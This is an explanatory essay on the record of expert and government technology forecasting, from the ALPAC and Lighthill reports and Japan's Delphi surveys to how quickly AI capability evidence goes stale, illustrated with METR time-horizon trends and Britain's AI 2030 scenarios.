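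Ten years later, the short-term prediction looked right. The European Commission bought a translation system called Systran in 1976, but the Commission's translators had to correct its output. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts with little editing, partly because the forecasts used a tiny vocabulary.

Fifty years later, in the autumn of 2016, Google began moving its free translation service to neural networks. The service already had more than 500 million users, most of whom read the output without any editing. ALPAC had made no forecast for 2016, and Yngve's "some day" had come. The committee had misjudged demand. It counted what American government scientists needed from Russian, and dismissed requests for free translations because people want unlimited amounts of almost anything free, which turned out to describe the market well. Hutchins also faults the committee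 for ignoring commerce and for comparing the output of general systems, two of them still prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration built for a restricted set of sentences.

### James Lighthill and British AI

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an American computer. The council's chairman chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to give an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to people, and named about 50 who had helped him, including leading American AI researchers. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, a later exchange about the episode, includes the view that choosing him was normal British practice and that he was really an "inside-outsider".

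In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. He approved of advanced automation, such as reading printed characters and storing chemical data, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He severely criticised the work meant to connect the two, which he labelled "Building Robots". The Science Research Council published his survey with replies by four specialists, including Donald Michie, Edinburgh's leading advocate of AI. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. Lighthill declined to write a summary because he thought the survey would help only people who read all of it.

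His independence was limited. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) finds that the council steered him fairly strongly before he began, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also stresses this. The chairman had chosen one person, so nobody else had to agree to the verdict, as with Théry's mission on information highways.

Ten years later, Lighthill looked mostly right. Nobody had built a general-purpose robot. He had called progress in machine translation and speech recognition very disappointing, and both were still weak. Around 1982, AI investment went to expert systems, programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to narrow problems. Expert systems were part of the automation he favoured, and he had listed combining a knowledge base with problem solving among its long-term aims.

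His division of the field had held up less well after fifty years. He had surveyed neural networks as models of the brain, but by 2023 they had become the common method for translation, speech recognition and much else in his first category. The same research had served both practical and scientific aims, though he had doubted that the two had enough in common to hold AI together as a subject. He was right that a robot as versatile as a person was a very long way off in 1973.

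### Did the reports delay the technology?

The ALPAC and Lighthill reports both have a reputation for killing research. Machine translation in the United States lost most of its government funding for about twenty years, and the public came to believe that ALPAC had judged it hopeless. Nelson (1967), reporting for the journal *Science*, suggested that ALPAC might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". In Britain, according to the overview printed with the Lighthill survey, the survey caused a loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade. AI did not become a major British programme again until after a research meeting in September 1982.

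The ALPAC report does not explain all the cuts to machine translation funding. Hutchins notes that government-funded projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and that Georgetown had no funding after 1963. Projects at Wayne State and Texas continued into the 1970s, and the Air Force kept supporting Systran throughout. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (Language Log, 2008) is a former student worker's account of a Harvard project that did close after the report. American military funding for AI also tightened in the early 1970s, partly because a 1969 law had restricted defence research to work with a clear military purpose, so support for AI was weakening independently of the Lighthill report.

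ALPAC recommended spending on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and on better human translation aided by machines. It wanted funders to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation soon. When the Academy's science policy committee feared that funders might read the report as a case for ending linguistics research, Pierce added an estimate of $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. ALPAC had put past government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years, or $2 million a year, so its plan would have given the broader subject more money than it had been getting. Hutchins estimates that only $12 million to $13 million of the $20 million went to translation research in the United States, which would make the increase larger.

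The funders took up the negative half of the report's advice more readily than the positive half, as the Academy's science policy committee had feared.

It is harder to judge whether the cuts delayed useful translation. Research continued in Europe and Japan, but it did not produce good automatic translation of general text in the decades that followed either. The method that eventually worked needed huge collections of text and very fast computers. If computing capacity doubles every eighteen months, the rule that Laffitte used for Minitel, it doubled 33 times between 1966 and 2016 and grew by a factor of more than eight billion. No translation budget could have bought that increase. Sparck Jones (1994) places the shift to massive language data last of the four phases in the field's history. But Hays's group at the RAND Corporation had been annotating Russian texts by computer in the 1960s,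 as Hirst (2013) describes, and steadier funding might have brought that approach back sooner. It is plausible that the cuts delayed the research by some years, but not that they delayed the technology by decades.

A committee that advises funders can help make its own pessimistic forecast come true, because funders put their money elsewhere. ALPAC's accuracy in 1976 is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

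### Which rules move the date

Several rules push a committee's finding toward later dates. When a committee wants to predict a technology's arrival and must be unanimous, its most sceptical member sets the date. Committees also reach later dates when they leave out anything that lacks an accepted method, as the climate panel did with the ice, or demand stronger evidence for a surprising date. Barring people with a financial stake may have the same effect if they expect the technology soonest. Where officials must concur, a department with plans to protect can add further delay.

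Other practices pull towards the middle. A committee that prints only its median hides the optimists' and the sceptics' estimates. Members who adjust their estimates to stay close to their colleagues' do so before drafting begins, and adding members to correct an imbalance moves the median towards the new members' estimates. The economist Ross Garnaut described the pull towards the group's view in climate science, and Brysse and colleagues point out that it should produce errors in both directions. It therefore can't explain a consistent lean towards caution.

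The spread of estimates survives when a committee records each member's estimate before discussion and publishes them all, or publishes dissents and replies beside the main text. Requiring unanimity helps in one way, since a single optimist can block a flat statement that nothing will happen for decades. The Lighthill volume contained its critics' replies, and the intelligence estimate on Iraq contained the State Department's objection, but both decisions followed the main finding. For the range to influence a decision, the committee has to put it in the finding itself, with the number of members who gave each date.

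## Foresight agencies that survey experts directly

A foresight unit can send specialists a questionnaire and publish their answers without waiting for a committee to agree on a text. Japan's government has done this about every five years since 1971. It has also gone back to check which forecasts came true, which governments rarely do.

### How a Delphi survey works

Foresight units mostly use the Delphi survey, which questions experts in rounds. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation created to assist the US Air Force, developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), RAND wanted to correct weaknesses in forecasts based on expert panels' opinions. Delphi respondents fill in forms and don't know who gave which answer, so it is harder for a senior member to sway the others than in a meeting.

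Suppose seven experts say when a technology will arrive.

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2036 |
| B | 2033 | 2038 |
| C | 2035 | 2040 |
| D | 2040 | 2042 |
| E | 2045 | 2045 |
| F | 2050 | 2047 |
| G | 2070 | 2055 |
| Median | 2040 | 2042 |
| Quartiles | 2033 and 2050 | 2038 and 2047 |

After the first round, the organiser sorts the years and takes the fourth, 2040, as the median. The second and sixth years are the quartiles, and roughly the middle half of the group falls between them. The organiser sends these three figures to everyone and asks them to reconsider. In the second round, the gap between the quartiles shrinks from 17 years to 9.

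The organiser has told the experts nothing except one another's answers, so the narrower range does not necessarily reflect better knowledge. Expert A may have changed her answer because she realised that better-informed colleagues expect a later date, which is a good reason, or only because she disliked standing out. The table would look the same either way. If the technology arrives in 2034, only the first range will have included the right year.

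Each expert also names one year without saying how sure they are, so the median of 2042 does not mean that the group sees an even chance by then. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem by asking experts for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability.

Real respondents change their answers less than these seven. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds of a Japanese survey from 2014. In the second round, respondents left unchanged 85 per cent of their dates for technical success and 82 per cent of those for use in society. Those who did change mostly moved towards the most common answer, so very early dates became later and very late ones earlier. The median moved by more than a year in about three topics out of ten, usually to two or three years later. The gap between the quartiles narrowed in 41 per cent of topics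 for technical success and 57 per cent for use in society.

Only 45 per cent of the first-round respondents answered the second round. Overall, the difference in first-round answers between people who dropped out and people who stayed was larger than the difference between the two rounds, so who replies can affect the results more than running a second round does.

Repeated survey rounds can also obscure a good forecast. In one Japanese survey, some respondents hinted that high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures once thought too warm for it, would arrive early. Physicists discovered them a few months later, in 1986, but the median forecast had not reflected this. For the 2014 survey, the organisers published the first-round answers as their main results to preserve the full spread of opinion.

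### What Japan asks and who answers

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of Japan's science ministry, has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992. Panels of specialists write a list of topics, each describing one result, such as the practical use of treatments that stop cancer from spreading. Respondents rate each topic's importance and say when, if ever, they expect the result to happen.

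The 2014 questionnaire covered 932 topics and had 4,309 respondents in its first round. People answered only the topics they chose, and each topic received an average of 64 answers in the first round and 29 in the second. About six in ten answers came from people who rated their own expertise on the topic as low. Respondents who chose "will not happen" or "don't know" gave no year, so the median leaves out the sceptics, as Müller and Bostrom's did.

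The dates also cluster on round years. For 362 of 931 topics, the median year for technical success was exactly 2025. Many respondents probably meant "in about ten years" and chose the nearest multiple of five.

NISTEP cut its list to 702 topics for the 11th survey, which 6,697 people answered in the first round and 5,352 in the second, according to *Preliminary Delphi Results of the 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019). In its invitation to the 12th survey (2024), NISTEP announced about 836 topics covering the period to 2055, with two rounds that summer.

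Over time Japan has relied less on the dates from its Delphi surveys. Cuhls (2016), a German specialist on Japanese foresight, explains that the early exercises consisted only of Delphi surveys, and that NISTEP began to add other methods with the seventh, in 2001. A reorganisation that year linked the results more closely to the council that sets science policy. The twelfth edition combines a Delphi survey with a search for early signs of change, a study of the futures that citizens want, and scenarios. Its general report came out in March 2026, and a Japanese news report on it (2026) describes a vision of society in 2050 in which people live alongside AI and robots as partners. This vision is a policy goal, so it can't be scored for accuracy as a dated forecast can.

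### How many forecasts came true

NISTEP can look back at an old survey each time it runs a new one. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the scores that panels awarded each of the first five surveys 17 or 18 years later. The Institute for Future Engineering, a research foundation that works for the government, wrote the study. The numbers of topics and respondents come from Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions* (2011).

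| Survey | Topics | Respondents | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Japanese officials usually say that about 70 per cent of the forecasts came true, fully or in part. The figure is accurate, but by 2009 only a tenth of the 1992 topics had been fully realised.

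The topics became harder, which explains some of the decline. In 1971 experts expected 24 per cent of the topics to be realised in the short term, and in 1992 fewer than 2 per cent. Later panels also wrote more topics about widespread use, which depends on customers and laws as well as engineers. The 1977 survey doesn't fit this explanation, since it had more short-term topics than the 1971 survey and fewer of them came true in full.

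Yokoo reports that information technology had the highest share of fully realised topics. Health, life science, the environment and security did well when partly realised topics were also counted, while transport and energy did badly. Topics that experts had expected to be realised early were realised more often. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and cost was a major reason in energy, transport and space.

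A second review covered the next two surveys as well. In its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the Institute for Future Engineering scored 1,596 topics, including 147 from 1992 that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. The reviewers looked for news reports and press releases, asked a network of specialists about unclear cases, and referred those still in doubt to panels. They too judged about 70 per cent of the topics to be fully or partly realised.

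The main weakness of these scores is that they do not measure whether the forecast dates were right. It was often hard to say exactly when something had arrived, so the judges did not compare the forecast year with the actual one. In the 2009 review, a result that experts had expected in 1987 counted as a success even if it came in 2008. The 70 per cent therefore shows that most of the things on the lists happened eventually. A forecaster who said that everything on the list would happen within 30 years would have earned the same score, so the score mostly measures how well the panels chose their topics.

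"Partly realised" is also a generous category. Yokoo lists 13 topics from 1992 that the judges thought had been partly realised more than five years early. One was AI that imitates the brain's process of thought. Another was that human effort would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, which the judges marked as partly realised at the end of 2009, although the planet was still warming.

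### Networks, cancer and cloning

The Japanese experts were good at describing the services that computer networks would offer. In 1971 they expected a worldwide reservation system for transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1992 they expected people to search a library of texts and films remotely by 2005. None of them used the word "internet". The 1992 respondents also expected an international ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone network, to cover almost every country by 2004, but a different technology took its place. Théry made much the same mistake in France. He foresaw what people would do online but expected them to do it over the telephone companies' network.

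In medicine, some forecast dates kept moving further into the future. In 1977 experts expected that techniques to stop cancer from spreading would arrive by 1993, 16 years later. The surveys of 1982, 1987 and 1992 repeated the topic, and each time the date was 15 to 21 years ahead. In NISTEP's ninth survey, completed in 2010, experts expected a drug that prevents the spread to reach general use by 2032. Elsewhere in biology, experts forecast dates that were too late. In 1992 they expected 46 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the judges counted 29 of these as at least partly realised.

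The clearest miss was on cloning. In 1996, NISTEP asked experts when it would be possible to clone livestock from a body cell, and their median answer was 2015. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep shortly afterwards, in February 1997. Experts surveyed in 1971 had come closer, expecting a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. Yokoo attributes the miss to using the median, which hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. That may be right, but nobody has shown that a few of the experts foresaw livestock cloning, and Dolly surprised most biologists.

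### The rise and fall of AI on the questionnaire

In a Japanese conference paper, two NISTEP researchers searched all the Delphi surveys for topics that mention AI (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025). They found 13 in the 1987 survey, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth edition.

The panels wrote the 2010 questionnaire about two years before neural networks began to transform image recognition. Hundreds of specialists answered it, but the panels had not asked them whether AI was about to improve. The gap was probably smaller than a search for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" would indicate, because some topics on speech or vision may not have used those words. Still, a survey can only measure changes of opinion on the questions it includes. Adding respondents does not shorten this delay, because it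 arises when the panels choose the questions.

The early topics included a workstation that would do a secretary's job and an AI chip that could understand emotions. One 2019 topic described a society where AI is so widespread that 30 per cent of working-age people do not work. The twelfth edition includes topics on general-purpose AI at or above the level of specialists, which comes close to general AI, and on measures to prepare for machines that surpass people. Respondents gave these two topics importance scores of 79 and 78, compared with 86 for using AI to create jobs and halve working hours. Kishimoto and Tomizawa compared the topics' importance and wording but did not track whether the expected dates had moved. Surveys of AI researchers have since tracked those dates more closely than the national surveys do.

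### Germany, Korea and Britain

Other governments took up the idea in the early 1990s. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024), a Japanese think tank, lists Germany's Delphi '93, a Korean exercise from 1993, and British and French exercises from 1994. German researchers translated the questions from Japan's fifth survey, which let them compare the two countries' experts on the same topics. However, any subject the Japanese panels had overlooked was likely to be missing from the German survey too. Korea's government repeated its survey about every five years. Britain combined its Delphi with specialist panels for different parts of the economy and later turned to scenarios, such as those from the Government Office for Science.

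### Are long-range forecasts better than chance?

Japan's scores can't show how well experts judge dates, but two American studies have tried to measure it, with different results.

The more pessimistic study is Mullins's from 2012, which the White House cited in 2016 for its finding that forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead rarely beat a coin toss. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces the study to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which wanted to know whether old technology forecasts could be evaluated systematically. Mullins and her team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, collected published forecasts, rewrote them as checkable statements, and looked for what had happened. The journal version, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and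 colleagues, 2013), tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two, the method and how far ahead it looked, made a statistically significant difference. Shorter-range forecasts did better. Forecasts that extrapolated from data were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would.

Whether "no better than a coin toss" is damning depends on how the researchers defined chance. A coin is right half the time only when a question has two possible answers, and a question about a year has many. Someone who picked a year at random from the next 30 would land within three years of the right one at most 7 times in 30, or 23 per cent, so experts who managed it half the time would be doing well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the researchers' definition of chance unconvincing.

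Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found more encouraging results. They asked specialists to judge how far each of a set of 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020 had come true. The forecasts covered drones, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. Overall accuracy was quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects such as firepower.

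Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Kott and Perconti's forecasters had to say what would exist by 2020, so a technology that arrived early did not count against them, whereas Mullins's team also checked whether the timing was right. Kott and Perconti's forecasts concerned weapons, and defence agencies fund technologies 20 to 30 years before they expect delivery. A well-informed author in the 1990s could describe the equipment of 2020 partly by knowing what the armed forces meant to buy, so some of the forecasts were closer to programme targets. Kott and Perconti's judges could also give credit for forecasts that had partly come true, as the Japanese panels did.

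The two studies do agree about which subjects are easiest to forecast. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* reviewed 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. Japan's forecasts also scored high for information technology, so four collections show the same pattern. The steady growth of computing power may explain it, since forecasters could extrapolate the trend. That trend is less useful for forecasting general AI, because nobody in those decades knew how much computing power it would need.

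Neither study has much on official reports, though Mullins's team included some. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than other forecasts before anyone could score them, and were correct about as often as the others.

Open Philanthropy reviewed older forecasts to learn how far ahead anyone can forecast, but concluded that they showed little. Many were too vague. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and hardly anyone had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Open Philanthropy paid Mullins for a 2018 follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but found that hard to learn from too.

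### Tournaments, markets and data mining

Forecasting tournaments fix most of these faults. Organisers write questions with clear answers, competitors give probabilities, and the organisers rank the competitors with a rule such as the Brier score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known tournaments. He also ran the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament funded by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity.

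Forecasting tournaments have produced the most reliable evidence about forecasting, but mainly about dates much closer than those a government wants for general AI. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within one to six months. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts included questions reaching 25 years ahead, but when he published it in 2005 he could score few forecasts beyond five years, and accuracy had already fallen towards chance at five years. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported on the longer forecasts and found that specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

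A prediction market uses prices instead of scores. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 per cent chance. Long horizons are a problem here too, because they distort prices. If a trader can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, a certain dollar in ten years is worth only 68 cents today (1 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.68), so the market would show a 68 per cent chance of something sure to happen. George Mason University avoided this by running a market in points instead of money. The market was part of ForeST, an IARPA programme that combined many experts' judgements on scientific milestones.

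A third approach uses data instead of opinions. Another IARPA programme, FUSE, developed software to spot emerging technologies in scientific papers and patents. *Quantitative Analysis of Technology Futures* (Ciarli, Coad and Rafols, 2015) reviews many such techniques and attributes the newer ones to growing computing power and data. Software can process far more text than any committee can read, and it can detect fields that no panel put on a questionnaire. But a rising number of papers does not show when a technology will arrive, and companies do not publish everything they do. NISTEP combined the two approaches for its 2019 survey, using software to group the 702 topics and experts to judge the result.

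IARPA also paid for the interviews by Sylak-Glassman and colleagues to find out whether anybody in government would use such tools. Some of the officials were interested in trend analysis, prediction markets for short-term questions, and alerts when a chosen indicator crossed a threshold. The alerts resemble the milestones that the White House recommended watching later the same year. But the officials wanted help keeping track of existing technologies more than they wanted forecasts. One request was for software that could follow a technology when researchers changed its name.

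The interviewees, both inside and outside the defence and intelligence agencies, also distrusted automated tools. They insisted that an analyst interpret and explain any result before it reached a decision-maker. This is a sensible safeguard against bad software, but it restores a step that direct surveys remove, in which an official summarises a range of dates in a sentence.

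## How old the evidence is by the time a report is read

A report's evidence age is the time from its evidence cut-off to the day someone reads it, whether the evidence came from a survey, a committee or one adviser. Readers rarely know this age because the cover shows only a publication date, but they can estimate it from the cut-off date and the publication dates of the report and its successor.

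### A formula for evidence age

Suppose the writers stop adding evidence c months before publication, and the next edition appears T months after publication. Someone who opens the report on its first day uses evidence that is c months old. Someone who opens it t months later uses evidence that is c + t months old, and the last reader before the new edition uses evidence that is c + T months old. If readers arrive at a steady rate, t averages T/2, so:

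average evidence age = c + T/2

An annual report that comes out six months after its cut-off gives its readers evidence between 6 and 18 months old, and 12 months old on average.

Cutting a month from c makes the evidence a month fresher for every reader, while cutting a month from T makes it only half a month fresher on average and takes more work, because the government has to write more editions. The government can sometimes reduce c by publishing a finished report sooner.

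Readers do not arrive at a steady rate. Many probably read a report in the weeks after its launch, which brings the average age of the evidence closer to c. Others keep using an old edition because they have not heard of the new one, so their evidence can be older than c + T.

### Britain's AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, developed five scenarios for AI in 2030 ahead of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025). GO-Science used the same experts and evidence for a companion paper, published in October 2023, on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The scenarios report has January 2024 on its cover, but GO-Science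 did not publish it until 28 April 2025. GO-Science replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) on 15 June 2026.

In the first edition GO-Science described frontier models as they stood in October 2023, so that month can serve as the cut-off:

- Evidence age at publication: October 2023 to April 2025 = 18 months.
- Evidence age at replacement: October 2023 to June 2026 = 32 months.
- Average for readers in between: 18 + 14/2 = 25 months.

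GO-Science admitted that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios "swiftly" for the summit, that it might have missed some evidence, and that parts of the report might soon become dated. It then published the report 15 months after the date on the cover. If it had published in January 2024, c would have been 3 months instead of 18, and outsiders could have used the scenarios while they were still current.

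During those 15 months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and the new US administration began to put growth ahead of safety. Both changes came in January 2025, before GO-Science published its original scenarios, and it later listed them among its reasons for writing new ones.

The late publication mattered less if departments already had the text. Some officials must have seen the work in 2023, since GO-Science prepared it for the summit, but it is unclear how many others did. In the 2026 edition, GO-Science reported that departments across government had used the scenarios "since their release", but the introduction gave no example. That indicates use after April 2025, when the evidence behind the scenarios was already 18 months old. Departments may well have used drafts in 2024, but GO-Science did not document it.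 Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article for civil servants, wrongly dates the release of the first set to 2023.

### What GO-Science kept and what it rewrote

GO-Science used the same method for both editions. In 2023 it chose five factors it considered both important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each factor it described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. Staff compared each outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that did not make sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and staff wrote a story about each.

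For the 2026 edition, GO-Science decided that the five factors still covered the main uncertainties. It made small changes after peer review, such as counting job losses as a separate, sixth factor. But it "entirely rewrote" the evidence behind the factors and wrote all the scenarios from scratch. One of them, Augmented Growth, had new themes and was meant to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

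The descriptions of AI in the 2023 scenarios therefore aged much faster than the questions they raised. In 2026, departments could still usefully ask who would control the best models, or how widely people would use them. But in "AI Disappoints", the 2023 scenario with the least progress, AI in 2030 had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. In "Slow Burn", one of the two slowest scenarios of 2026, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. GO-Science judged that AI had already passed experts in some fields by 2026, so anyone who tested a policy against "AI Disappoints" that spring was probably preparing for a future that could no longer happen.

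This does not show that the experts were wrong in 2023. Two of the five original scenarios had the highest possible score for capability, and GO-Science gave no probabilities for any of them. The range of scenarios was wide enough in 2023, but its lower end went out of date.

### What six months costs in a fast field

The more a subject has changed since a report's cut-off, the more the report misleads its readers. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has a way to measure this change for AI. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

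In the 2026 edition, GO-Science cited METR's finding that the longest horizon had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These two figures imply a doubling time:

- 12 hours = 720 minutes, and 720 ÷ 4 = 180, so the horizon grew 180-fold.
- 180 is about 2 to the power of 7.5, so it doubled 7.5 times.
- 23 months ÷ 7.5 ≈ 3.1 months, or about 93 days.

METR's own estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles depends on the starting year. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. With more tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. GO-Science's two figures, which start in March 2024, fit the 89-day estimate well. The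 UN panel's range of four to seven months is closer to the other two.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9-fold | 7-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| GO-Science's two figures | 93 days | 3.9-fold | about 60-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2-fold | about 70-fold |

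Actual models give similar results. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a horizon of about three and a half hours. Six months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. A report that stopped taking evidence in August and came out in February would have described models with less than a third of the newest model's horizon.

GO-Science published its first edition 18 months after the evidence cut-off. GPT-4, the leading model at the cut-off, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Less than two weeks before publication, OpenAI released o3, which had a horizon of about two hours. That is 35 times as long as GPT-4's, or 17 times on METR's older set of tasks. A manager might hire a freelancer for a two-hour task but would not bother to delegate a three-minute one.

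Expert forecasts can age just as fast. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By 5 March her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative to her (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An official report that quoted her January forecast could hardly have cleared review by then.

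### How much weight the doubling time can bear

The horizon estimates are imprecise. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. METR has few very long tasks, it has often had to guess how long they take people, and the best models have nearly saturated the benchmark. The doubling time since March 2024 was about 3.6 months if the true figure was 5.3 hours, and about 2.3 months if it was 66. At either rate, the horizon at least triples during a six-month delay.

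A more awkward problem is that equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for an AI model as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GO-Science's figures start at 4 minutes, so some of the 7.5 doublings were relatively easy. Starting later avoids the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of about an hour. Going from one hour to 12 in a year takes about 3.6 doublings of 3.3 months each, which is only slightly slower than the rate from GO-Science's figures.

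*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, also found that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute values. Errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The author could not, however, test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

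The benchmark also may not match ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can usually mark the answers, while most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a six-month delay matters less than the table suggests for a report on office work, and the table is a better guide for a report on what the models can do in a test. GO-Science warned that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability, and it did not base its scenarios on the trend alone.

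METR has also begun to run out of hard tasks. Since May 2026 it has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. GO-Science's 12-hour figure is now ten months old, and officials who want to replace it will find a less exact number.

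### How long reports take to produce

A report that takes years to write can still contain recent evidence, because a committee can add new findings until it sends its draft to reviewers. The interval c may then cover only the review, the corrections and the printing. But a body that needs four years to write a report will not replace it often, so T will be long.

The National Academies usually take 12 to 18 months from commission to release. Their study of AI and work took nearly 47 months from the law that ordered it to its release, and some 26 of those months passed before the committee met in person. Most of the committee's work took place in the other 20, including briefings from outside experts, nine online meetings, drafting and review. Arguments over policy advice can't explain the time, because the agreed task ruled out recommendations. The study replaced one from 2017, so the interval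 between reports, T, was about seven years. Even if the 2017 committee had added evidence until the day of publication, that evidence would have been three and a half years old on average when readers used it.

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment usually took one to two years to complete a full assessment. Critics said this was too slow for the pace of legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. But when Congress closed the office, its opponents mainly argued that other agencies already did the same work.

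The Government Accountability Office, which took over part of the job, planned its schedules around the legislative calendar. According to EPTA's 2012 description, it aimed to issue each technology assessment within 12 months of starting, including internal review and time for the agencies concerned to comment. A 2019 review of the help available to Congress still found a gap in short and medium-length reports. GAO has since published 53 two-page briefings called Spotlights, which take three months each, according to its *Science and Technology* (2025). It has also begun issuing shorter assessments faster, on subjects such as generative AI, and it answers some questions from members of Congress within 24 hours.

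| Product | Time from start to finished text or release |
|---|---|
| National Academies study of AI and work | Nearly 47 months |
| Office of Technology Assessment, full assessment | Usually 1 to 2 years |
| National Academies consensus study | Usually 12 to 18 months |
| Government Accountability Office, technology assessment | 12 months or less (target) |
| Government Accountability Office, Spotlight | 3 months |
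| Australian rapid report on generative AI | Less than 2 months |
| Government Accountability Office, consultation | As little as 24 hours |

### What a fast report leaves out

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Australia's science minister asked for a report on generative AI the following February. Genevieve Bell and three other academics delivered it on 24 March 2023, through the Australian Council of Learned Academies. The government published it on 1 June, six months after ChatGPT's release, when the evidence was a little over two months old. The National Academies' study took two years and the British scenarios took 29 months.

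A schedule of weeks is too short for most of the Academies' procedure. The 20 days for public comment on a committee's membership would have used up much of the time, and there was no time for a series of open meetings or a long exchange between a committee and its reviewers.

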